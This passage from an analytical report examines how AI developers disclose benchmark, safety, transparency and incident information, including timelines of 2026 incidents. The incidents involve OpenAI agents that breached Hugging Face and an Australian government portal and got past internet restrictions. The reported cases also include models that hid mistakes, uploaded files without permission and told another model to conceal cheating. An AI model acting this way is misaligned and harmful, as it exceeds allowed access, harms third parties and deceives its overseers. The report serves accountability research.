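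A better study would record whether developers state the model version, harness, number of attempts and subset of tasks for each score they publish. Researchers could then compare developers whose models an independent evaluator starts testing on a benchmark with developers whose models it doesn't test. If the tested developers began to state fewer of these conditions for their other benchmarks, relative to the untested ones, that would be evidence of displacement; if they stated more, it would be evidence of spillover. Researchers could also retest old models that developers still offer to see whether earlier scores were inflated.

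Finding a fair comparison group would be hard, since evaluators usually start with the best-known developers, who may have been improving their reports anyway. Benchmarks also go out of use quickly. Astra got nearly everything right on ARC-AGI-3 about six months after ARC Prize released it, and once several models can do that, developers will have little reason to keep reporting their scores. Researchers may get only a few launches on each benchmark before they have to start again with another.

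## Safety tests and transparency: what AI developers publish beside their benchmark scores

When outsiders repeat a developer's benchmark tests, they usually get similar scores. But developers publish much less about matters that no popular leaderboard ranks, such as how easily a user can talk a model into helping with a crime, what data it learned from, and how much electricity its training used. Researchers have tracked some of these matters for several years, so they can see whether developers have become less open. It is much harder to tell whether attention to benchmark scores is the reason for any decline.

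### Shared benchmarks for capability and for safety

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) is a chapter of the latest AI Index, a yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It lists nine benchmarks of capability and nine of "responsible AI", and ticks the ones that developers reported for seven leading models. The responsible AI benchmarks include BBQ, a test for social bias; HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests; and SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy. The table below counts the ticks.

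| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Developers filled 57% of the table's cells for capability benchmarks and 8% of those for responsible AI benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with reported results on more than two responsible AI benchmarks. Google reported eight capability benchmarks for Gemini 3 and no responsible AI benchmarks, so a general reluctance to publish test results can't explain the missing responsible AI results. The AI Index pointed out the same gap in its 2024 and 2025 editions.

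A developer with a blank cell may still have tested its model for safety. Stanford HAI notes that the leading companies run internal evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but rarely report results on tests that competitors also use. A developer could publish a hundred-page safety report and still have an empty column. Readers would learn a lot about that model but couldn't tell whether it was safer than a competitor's, and often couldn't repeat the tests.

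Some blanks may also be due to the age of the benchmarks. BBQ dates from 2021 and most of the others from 2024, and a developer has little reason to keep reporting a test that every new model passes. The AI Index also made the capability list easier to fill. One row in that list counts any of three versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so a developer that moves to a newer version keeps its tick. Most of the responsible AI rows name only one test.

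But capability benchmarks become outdated too, and developers move on to new ones that let them compare their models. OpenAI left SWE-bench Verified out of its coding tests for Astra, but its table still compared Astra with Anthropic's models on other tests. Age can explain why developers drop a particular safety test, but not why they haven't settled on a common replacement.

Some subjects are hard to test with a single measure. Stanford HAI gives the example of fairness, where a measure that suits a hiring tool may be useless for medical diagnosis. It says that tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or resists attempts to trick it, apply more uniformly. Developers still vary widely in whether and how they report those tests.

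The best-known independent evaluators, Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics, so they don't fill the gap. Safety rankings do exist, such as AILuminate, on which several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use and every model did worse when testers tried to get round its safeguards. But if few customers follow such rankings, a developer loses little by leaving safety benchmarks out of its own announcement.

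OpenAI and Anthropic have released several models since the AI Index compiled its tables, and their system cards still rely partly on tests that outsiders can't run, such as Astra's hallucination test.

### What developers report about social impact

The AI Index tables cover a single point in time, while *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers several years of developers' reports. It examines 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The study looks for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

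Each report was scored from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report that said nothing got 0, and a vague statement such as "we check for bias" got 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method got 2, and a result with enough detail for readers to understand it got 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

That comparison makes developers look worse than they are. Reuel and colleagues found the outside sources by searching for work on each subject, so an outsider who published nothing about bias isn't in the data, while a developer that published nothing about it got a zero. An outside paper that covered bias thoroughly but no other subject would average only 0.43 across all seven subjects, so an average of 2.64 is plausible only if it leaves out the subjects that each source didn't cover.

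However, 0.77 may overstate how much developers report at release. The study's quarterly figures work out to an average of about 0.56 for the 186 release reports, so the 0.77 figure probably includes reports that developers published later.

The changes over time are more informative. The next table combines the quarterly averages for release reports, weighted by the number of models.

| Period | Models | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental cost | All seven subjects |
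|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| First half of 2025 | 36 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 11 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Environmental impact went from the best-reported of these subjects to the worst. Reuel and colleagues date the decline from the third quarter of 2023, but much of it had happened before then in their quarterly averages. Reporting on sensitive content held up better until 2025. In the third quarter of that year, reporting recovered sharply on most subjects but not on environmental impact. The recovery is based on 11 models, so a few thorough reports could have produced it.

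Part of the longer decline may come from changes in which developers released models. Over the whole period, Meta averaged 2.75 for reporting on environmental cost, the non-profit institute Ai2 1.5, OpenAI 0.29 and Anthropic 0. A year with many models from Meta and the non-profits will therefore score higher than a year with many from OpenAI and Anthropic, even if no developer changes how it reports. Anthropic's zero can't be a case of displacement, because it never reported on environmental cost in the first place.

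Some developers became less open. Meta tested its earlier models for bias and reported the results in detail, but its most recent release contains only vague mentions of bias testing. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines in reporting at Google and Anthropic.

They also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025, and the interviewees' answers suggest that visibility matters. One said that sensitive content gets more attention because people know more about it and it is easier to measure. Another said that companies worry about toxic output because it already features in their assessments of reputational risk, while bias and unequal performance are less closely linked to reputation. The working conditions of data labellers and moderators are reported least often, appearing in only 8% of release reports, or about 15 of the 186.

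Lack of public attention is a weaker explanation for why developers don't report environmental impact. One interviewee called it "a touchy subject" and said that companies that don't want to look bad report nothing. If that is typical, developers stopped reporting it because the public had started to care.

This is consistent with the attention models if growing concern about data centres added more readers who would react badly to a published figure than readers who would notice a missing one. In that case, the cause was scrutiny of environmental impact, and scrutiny of benchmark scores contributed little.

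### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on a much wider range of facts. The project, led mainly from Stanford, began in 2023. It gives each company a point for each of 100 facts that it adequately discloses about its main model, such as the size of the training data, the results of risk tests before release, and how the company enforces its rules for users. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025.

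Much of the first rise came from new information that companies published when the researchers asked for it. In 2023 the researchers collected public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report, and the 14 that did so published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their models.

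Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when companies corrected or added to their answers after the researchers sent them their draft scores, and the average rose by nearly 10 points. Eight of the 13 companies also described how they protect a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft, some for the first time. Other researchers had found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would take such precautions had published nothing about them by the end of 2024.

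The fall from 58 to 40 is easier to misread because the two averages cover different groups of companies. Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were not in the 2024 edition, and they averaged about 21. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a paper from November, describes the fall as an average decrease of 17 points and concludes that companies have not improved over time. It uses the 2025 edition, which seems to be the latest.

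The table shows eight of the nine companies scored in both years. The ninth, AI21 Labs, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, though its score fell slightly in the last year.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
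| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |

These eight companies averaged 53 in 2024 and 47 in 2025, a fall of about 6 points. Changes in the list of companies therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the headline fall. Some companies' scores changed much more than the average, with IBM gaining 31 points and Mistral losing 37.

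The method of collecting information also changed. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to prepare reports for Anthropic and Mistral from what those two had published. Companies whose reports the researchers prepared scored about half as much as the others, partly because companies that cooperate can reveal facts that nobody could find by searching, and partly because secretive companies may be less likely to cooperate. Some of Mistral's fall may therefore come from the change of method, but Meta wrote its own report in both years and still lost 29 points.

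### Old indicators and new ones

The researchers also rewrote most of the 100 indicators. Nine stayed the same, 36 came from older ones that they modified, split or merged, and 55 were new. They made some indicators stricter. A company used to get a point for saying that its model could do "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it deliberately trained the model to have. They relaxed others, and a company can now get a point for saying that it doesn't have a piece of information and naming the supplier that does.

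Companies did not do worst on the new topics, as they should have if the new questions were simply harder. They disclosed 43% of what the researchers asked for about monitoring a model after release, where every question is new, and 26% about computing, where the questions are largely the same as before. This comparison is rough, because some facts are more sensitive than others, whether the question is old or new. It would be better to compare each company's answers on the nine unchanged indicators in 2024 and 2025.

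Wan and colleagues give examples of what happened to those nine:

| Company | What it disclosed in 2024 | What it disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | It trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) | Nothing about the amount |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure provided its computing | Nothing about the provider |
| Meta | It used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
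| Mistral | Its model has open weights, so anyone can download it | Its model has closed weights |

The first two are plain withdrawals of information. Meta's is only partial. A reader who wants to know how much computing went into the model may find the hours more useful than the number of chips. Mistral lost a point because it changed what it sold, and it was fully open about the change. A falling score can therefore reflect business decisions as well as less openness.

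Developers have also cut back on disclosures that concern safety more directly. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, such as helping with terrorism or giving unqualified medical advice, but published no similar list, and no technical report, for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems detect and ban people who misuse the model. Its card for o3 contains much less detail about enforcement.

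These examples are better evidence than the averages that companies have become less candid, since they compare the same company's answers to the same kind of question. But the researchers chose them to illustrate declines, so they can't show how common declines are.

*What Carries Forward?* (2026) avoids the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 indicators from the 2025 Index to 41 models or groups of models from 17 families, covering reports up to August 2026. But it is limited to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and leaves out the later stages in which developers do much of their safety work.

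The Index has other weaknesses as a test of displacement. Companies supplied many of the answers themselves, and there are no comparable scores for companies it left out. It also scrutinizes transparency, whereas a test of displacement needs a change in scrutiny of something else, such as benchmark scores. The companies didn't control the change in scrutiny, though, because the Index's researchers chose when to start asking questions.

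### The fact that no developer publishes

All 13 companies in the 2025 edition except Midjourney published tests of what their models can do. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests. None adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which a benchmark's questions also appear in the model's training data.

A model may have memorized the answers to benchmark questions that were in its training data. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, 40 of which were in the training data. If the model gets all 40 right and 96 of the other 160, it scores 68% overall but only 60% on the questions it wasn't trained on. An outside evaluator who reruns the test will also get 68%.

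For most models, only the developer can measure the overlap between benchmark questions and training data, because outsiders can't search the training data. Outsiders watch the benchmark score but not the undisclosed overlap, though both matter in judging the model, and this is probably the clearest such case in AI.

It still isn't evidence of displacement, because the indicator was new in 2025 and there is no earlier score for comparison. Developers may also have said nothing because overlap is hard to detect. An exact copy of a question is easy to look for, but a translation or close paraphrase is harder to find and may help the model just as much. And a developer that published an overlap of 3% might look worse than a competitor that had never checked. The same problem discourages companies from measuring their waste water.

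Developers reported less on risks than on capabilities. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. Nine described the risks they had considered, which is easy to do and doesn't show how the model performed.

### Developers that publish bad news

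Some system cards contain findings that a company trying only to look good would leave out. OpenAI stated that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers and outside researchers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers to catch signs of misbehaviour, so OpenAI was admitting that this check had become weaker. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also include unflattering safety findings. Wan and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier published information about how its products affected users' mental health after release. They say it disclosed significantly more on this subject than Anthropic did.

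OpenAI's admission in a system card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor is fairly strong evidence against the idea that developers report honestly only where outsiders can check. Hardly anyone outside the company could have measured the change, so OpenAI could have said nothing at little immediate risk. A simple count of benchmarks misses such admissions completely, because they don't fill any cell in the AI Index's tables.

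The admissions are less useful for judging whether developers report selectively. When a developer writes that a model's reasoning is harder to monitor, readers learn about a problem it chose to describe, but not about any problems it found and left out. Boiral could check companies' reports against the news, but outsiders have no equivalent record of a developer's internal test results unless an incident or a leak reveals them.

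Developers may also have reasons besides honesty to publish bad news. A safety problem can suggest that a model is unusually capable, and warning customers may protect the company if something goes wrong. The law also increasingly requires some disclosure. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, note that the EU's AI Act and a California law oblige developers to disclose safety risks, mainly for models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The findings are just as useful to readers, but we can't infer from them how the same companies would treat a problem that was embarrassing, legally risky and easy to hide.

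### Four explanations for the gaps

Legal and political risk is a good explanation for some of what companies leave out. Copyright holders have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, so a list of data sources could help the next plaintiff. Companies disclosed only 15% of the information about the properties of their data that the Transparency Index covers, and eight of the 13 disclosed none of it. Results of risk tests could similarly help customers who sue over a harm. By contrast, every company published its terms of use, which help it in court. One of Reuel's interviewees said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". But IBM, which is subject to the same copyright law, got every available point for the inputs to its models, including data. Its data sources may be easier to defend, or its lawyers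 may be less cautious.

A lack of good tests is a weaker explanation for the gaps in reporting. It is a plausible reason for saying little about privacy or the treatment of data workers, and interviewees said that designing a new evaluation takes a lot of time. But it can't explain why developers stopped reporting things they had already reported. Some developers estimated their emissions in 2022, and Meta still published an estimate of 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases from training Llama 4, although energy use is hard to convert into emissions when a supplier won't reveal where its data centre is. Ten of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed none of the main environmental facts.

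Competition explains why developers keep quiet about computing and model design. Google told the Index researchers that the amount of computing it used, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Developers disclose least about computing for the models thought to have used the most. Wan and colleagues connect the withdrawals to AI's shift from a research field, where people publish their methods, to a commercial market.

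*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* adds that developers may cite safety and security to defend limited transparency. That argument is reasonable for details that would help an attacker. But Anthropic and Google, which have used it for other indicators, still disclosed enough about how they prevent theft of their models to earn the point on that indicator.

Unlike these three explanations, displacement requires scrutiny of benchmarks to have made something worse, and the Transparency Index scores show a pattern it would predict. Five of the eight companies in the table above (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI) also have a model on the AI Index's list of leading models, and their average transparency score fell from 52 to 34. The other three, Amazon, IBM and Writer, are less prominent in the competition for benchmark scores, and their average rose from 54 to 69. Including AI21 Labs,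 which is not on the list either, would make that rise smaller but would not reverse it.

As a difference-in-differences estimate, this would be a relative fall of 33 points, but the two groups are poor matches. The three companies that aren't on the list sell mainly to other businesses, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that such companies scored far higher than the rest, especially on the inputs to their models. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on that model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about the training data that most chatbot users don't have. IBM advertises its models as ones companies can trust. IBM's rise could come from customers who want to know more, and the other companies' fall from commercial rivalry or lawsuits, without benchmark scrutiny affecting either.

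Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* argues that how much a company discloses depends mainly on how highly it prioritises disclosure, rather than on industry-wide incentives. Transparency scores ranged from 14 to 95 in the same year, which suggests that companies have a lot of freedom. But a company's priorities respond to its incentives, and a company that sells to banks has different incentives from one that sells to the public.

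Lack of staff time seems to be a minor reason why developers don't disclose more. One company declined to take part in the 2025 Index because its team was too busy, and a non-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that it lacked research staff. But Writer, a start-up, disclosed far more than Google, Meta or OpenAI, which can afford to hire people for this work.

Limited attention is a more plausible explanation. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on the website Hugging Face. They found that three-quarters of model cards said something specific about safety, but that a model's popularity was almost unrelated to how much its card said. If users noticed missing safety information, we would expect more popular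 models to have fuller cards. But the study measured the cards' content crudely, by counting keywords, and all 500 models are popular to some degree.

A company that fears its competitors has reason to hide its computing, data and model design, but not how it enforces its rules for users or which harmful behaviour it tries to prevent. Meta lost 8 points on the inputs to its models, 13 on the models themselves and their risks, and 8 on how people use them. OpenAI became less forthcoming about enforcement, which is of little commercial use to anyone else. Trade secrets can't explain losses like these, but a company might well have stopped publishing the information if it expected few people to miss it, which would be consistent with displacement. To show that displacement caused the losses, researchers would need to show that the same companies would have kept publishing this information if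 outsiders had paid less attention to their benchmark scores.

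## Incidents and internal use of AI models: what became public, and when

System cards and the Transparency Index describe models that customers can buy or download. Developers also run models that nobody outside the company can use, to write code, produce training data and check other models. Outsiders paid these models little attention until the middle of 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and by September journalists, governments and independent researchers were looking for more cases. The dates that have since become public give some idea of how long developers had known about such incidents before anyone else did.

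### A disclosure system built around releases

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model when its developer releases it. The developer publishes benchmark scores and a system card, independent evaluators rerun the tests, and customers find faults. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models, can begin months before release, and a model the company never releases may never get a system card.

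In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, so they can't show whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. They recommend that audits also cover internal deployments, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

A system like this would have missed the main model behind the July breach. CyberScoop reports that only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the model, for internal research. OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model" in its first public statement, on 21 July, but said a week later that the model was an internal-only prototype the company had never meant to release. Someone who had read every system card for OpenAI's products would have had no reason to know it existed.

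*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that developers could publish about the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of models they use internally. A developer could say, for example, how long its internal models work without a person steering them, what share of the changes to its training software a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it. Developers already publish some of this information. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding model, Codex, to debug a training run, and Anthropic has said that it used its Mythos model widely inside the company in the later stages of the model's development.

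Charnock and colleagues also explain why a developer may say no more than that. Details of its safeguards could help an attacker or a misbehaving model get round them. Disclosing how it divides its computing power could reveal its research plans, and news that it was moving more of that power to internal use might push competitors to do the same. Regular testing of internal models costs money. Admitting that models work with little human oversight could attract attention from the public or regulators.

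Charnock and colleagues think developers could deal with most worries about disclosure by publishing summaries, delaying publication, or showing the details in confidence to auditors and regulators. The last option has some precedent. A researcher from METR, which tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't fully remove the worry about reputation, because the auditor or regulator may dislike what it sees.

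A developer protecting trade secrets, or protecting its safeguards from attackers, would keep quiet about good safeguards as well as bad ones, while a developer worried about its reputation would hide only the bad ones. Outsiders who see almost nothing can't tell the two kinds of developer apart, and an embarrassed company can say it is being careful about security.

### The dates of the 2026 incidents

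The table gives four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the developer discovered it, when the developer told the people affected, and when the public found out. Only the time from discovery to publication bears on selective disclosure, because a developer can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed. Dashes mark missing dates.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered by developer | Notice to those affected | Made public | By whom |
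|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July, the attack; 21 July, OpenAI's part in it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australian government |
| Posts on a German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Weeks before publication | – | 4 September | Researchers and Reuters |
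| Six reports of misbehaving models (OpenAI) | October 2025 to August 2026 | – | – | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Trouble with an internally used model, and a pause (OpenAI) | Before July | – | – | July | OpenAI |
| Breaches of three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's incident | May | – | – | September | Press, then Google |
| Meta's incident | Months earlier | – | – | August | Meta |

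The discovery column is the most important one, and it has many gaps. Outsiders can often work out when something happened from logs or edit histories, but only the developer knows when its staff found out. The column's dates for the Hugging Face breach and the Medicare portal come from OpenAI's own report and from Australian government documents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosure covered breaches during misconfigured tests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed such incidents months after the fact. Without discovery dates, readers cannot tell whether each company kept quiet for months or took months to notice.

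### Two delays at OpenAI, taken apart

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI apparently didn't know either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it with the attack and told Hugging Face on 20 July, and went public on 21 July.

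Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that roughly ten days passed between the attack and the confirmation that OpenAI's models were behind it. OpenAI learned of the attack about five days in, when Hugging Face announced it, but by its own dates it didn't connect the attack with its models until 20 July. It published the next day, when it had little to gain from silence because law enforcement was already involved and Hugging Face was studying the evidence on its own servers. An honest company and a calculating one would probably both have published about that quickly.

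The date of discovery is also unclear. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw agents getting disallowed access to the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff took a compromised system offline, and testing resumed two days later. The managers responsible for handling incidents didn't understand how significant the agents' behaviour was, and OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. So some people at OpenAI knew that models were misbehaving weeks before the company knew that the models had harmed anybody. This resembles the case of the manufacturer's water readings that never leave the plant's spreadsheet, and the fault lies in how OpenAI handled the warnings rather than in how open it was about them.

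OpenAI also monitored its models less in these tests, which outsiders weren't watching, than in its public products. It says the guardrails in those products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, but it had left them out of the tests. It had a reason unrelated to publicity, since a test of what a model can do at its most dangerous works only with the safeguards off.

OpenAI's later disclosures about the breach came under pressure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 24 July the company promised a full technical report but gave no date, a day after its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the two companies' accounts at the end of July. On 26 August OpenAI published 37 pages, and METR and Redwood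 Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The outside review therefore didn't cover the signals of May and June, for which OpenAI is the main source.

Disclosure took much longer in the Medicare case. In June, an OpenAI model researching Australian spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the American date, to 10 September, when OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this was "way too long".

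Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* makes it possible to split those 84 days into the time before and after OpenAI knew of the breach. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach for up to 55 days, and then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling the agency, so only the second period can count as withholding.

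Twenty-nine days is long compared with the roughly one day OpenAI took to tell Hugging Face. Scrutiny may explain the difference, because Hugging Face was already looking for its attacker, while nobody in Australia was looking for an intruder. Urgency may also explain it. When OpenAI traced the July attack, stolen credentials might still have been usable, whereas the model had been in the Medicare portal two months earlier and seems to have reached no patient records. Two incidents are too few to tell these explanations apart.

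The first account that Services Australia received was also incomplete. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, according to the public account of 28 September, the model retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI may have learned more in those 18 days, but in the meantime the agency had rated the incident as low impact, and a briefing for its minister had repeated that there was no evidence of access to credentials.

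The government was responsible for some of the silence after 10 September. OpenAI had sent its message to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the Prime Minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days later. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might publish the incident soon, and the agency's head of information security replied that he would ask the company not to publish without mutual agreement. A researcher who judged OpenAI's candour by the publication date would blame the company for days when the people affected wanted it to stay quiet.

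In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it should have handled its response better. The apology also covers activity on three other public bodies' websites. In most of these cases, the models seem to have collected information that was already public or close to it. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October in the absence of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

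### What OpenAI knew and didn't publish

The clearest case of withholding was also the least harmful. In the spring, OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

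OpenAI's explanation was that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The first claim is reasonable, since the agents stole nothing and damaged little. The second is harder to accept, because describing a type of misbehaviour in a research paper doesn't tell anyone that the company's agents did it to somebody else's website. OpenAI seems to have accepted this distinction. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, it wrote that it was past time to define standards for sharing incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models".

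On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. The reports describe, among other things, models that hid mistakes from users, uploaded files to the internet without permission, and in one case told another model to conceal that it had cheated. OpenAI published these cases before anyone outside the company had exposed them, which makes them some of the better evidence of openness in 2026, though heavy criticism of OpenAI prompted the framework.

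Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a possible incident, and the company's safety teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the deadlines.

| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, perhaps including notice to third parties | No fixed timetable |

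Cases that harm an outsider tend to fall into the bottom row. This is reasonable, because publishing a weakness before the victim has fixed it would help attackers. But at any moment, the published reports will lean towards cases that harmed nobody. By Marquis, Toffel and Zhou's definition, the company would look selective for a while without anyone intending it.

The Medicare portal incident is an example of this effect. OpenAI had known about it for more than a month when it published the six reports, yet none of them seems to have mentioned it. Tom's Hardware suggests that the framework allows this omission, because incidents affecting third parties take the slow route. Services Australia had taken the portal offline only the day before the reports came out, so waiting was defensible on 16 September, but that doesn't explain why the agency had heard nothing until 10 September.

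CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports OpenAI's warnings that the six cases it released were only an initial set, didn't reflect the full range or severity of incidents, and didn't show how often such behaviour occurs. Readers who take in those warnings will know that the reports are incomplete, but not what is missing.

### Did more reporting follow, and did something else go quiet?

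Developers published more about incidents from July onward than before. All eight disclosures in the table date from July or later, although several of the events happened in the spring and one in the previous October. The increase could reflect greater candor, more frequent misbehavior by models, or staff looking harder for it.

There were probably more incidents, and OpenAI probably also detected more of them. In its July account of trouble with a model it used internally, OpenAI said that earlier models had been less persistent and had given up where the new one found a way round its restrictions. The company's review of billions of past runs was also bound to find cases it had missed.

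Suppose a developer's models misbehave 20 times in the first half of a year. Staff notice 4 of the cases and publish 2. In the second half the models misbehave 30 times, and the staff, who have started looking for such cases, notice 20 and publish 8. The number of published cases has quadrupled, but the share of noticed cases that are published has fallen from 50% to 40%. Outsiders see only the published counts. To judge the developer's candour, they would also need the counts of noticed cases, which are in its internal records.

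The more interesting change in 2026 is in what developers noticed, and it looks like spillover. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach led it to search earlier activity for other victims, and that this search found the Medicare case. Outsiders were searching too. CNA notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them. This is how spillover through search should work, but the improvement was in an unwatched matter very close to the watched one, since both were incidents involving the same company's agents.

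The wiki episode is the best candidate for displacement. If Reuters is right, OpenAI's leaders stayed silent about it while the Hugging Face breach was taking up their attention, as we would expect if tasks compete for attention. However, OpenAI did not publish the October 2025 case until September, about eleven months later, and most of that time came before the breach. Silence about misbehaviour that harmed nobody therefore seems to have begun before the scrutiny. This looks more like Alder, the invented company whose gap was there all along, than like Cedar.

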